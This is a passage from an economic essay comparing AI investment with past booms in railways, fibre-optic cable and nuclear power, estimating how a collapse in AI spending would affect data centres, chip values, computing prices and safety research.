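AI also differs from these technologies in that it might replace human labour in general. Odlyzko notes that the early railways increased the demand for horses, which both supporters and opponents had expected to fall, because railways created more trade and people needed horses to get goods to and from the stations. Workers have often benefited from new machines in the same way. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, workers might not benefit this time, and the history of railway investment would be a poor guide to what companies could earn.

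Investors in these technologies did not have to consider the risk of human extinction. The closest case was nuclear power, whose dangers frightened the public, and that fear affected the industry largely through regulators.

### If investment in AI collapsed

A crash would probably delay the largest new data centres and the models that need them. Companies might finish buildings that were nearly complete, as the railways did, and cancel the rest. Governments could shorten the delay if they feared falling behind, as they did in 1983.

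AI would be unlikely to have another 25-year slump, because customers now pay for it on a large scale. Anthropic earns far more from its customers than it spends serving them. If it went bankrupt because of its other commitments, a new owner would have good reason to keep selling its models and to pay for at least some research. Published models would also remain available, and engineers would keep finding ways to get more out of them, as they did with nuclear reactors.

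AI equipment would not last as well as railways or cable. In the earlier example of $1 trillion of data centres, if nobody bought new chips for five years, the $650 billion of existing chips would be worn out or obsolete, and the $350 billion of buildings would have lost a quarter of their value. About $260 billion of the trillion would be left. A long collapse would therefore set AI back more than the fibre crash set back the internet.

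A short collapse might do the opposite for some developers. If the price of computing fell by 89%, as the price of the link between Los Angeles and New York did, a training run that costs $5 billion today would cost $550 million. Prices probably wouldn't fall that far, because owners would switch off their chips rather than sell computing for less than the electricity costs. But even a smaller fall would let universities, governments and new companies train models they can't afford now.

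A pause in frontier training would give safety researchers time to catch up, and cheaper computing would also help them. But many of them work for the companies that would be running out of money, so some would lose their jobs during the pause.
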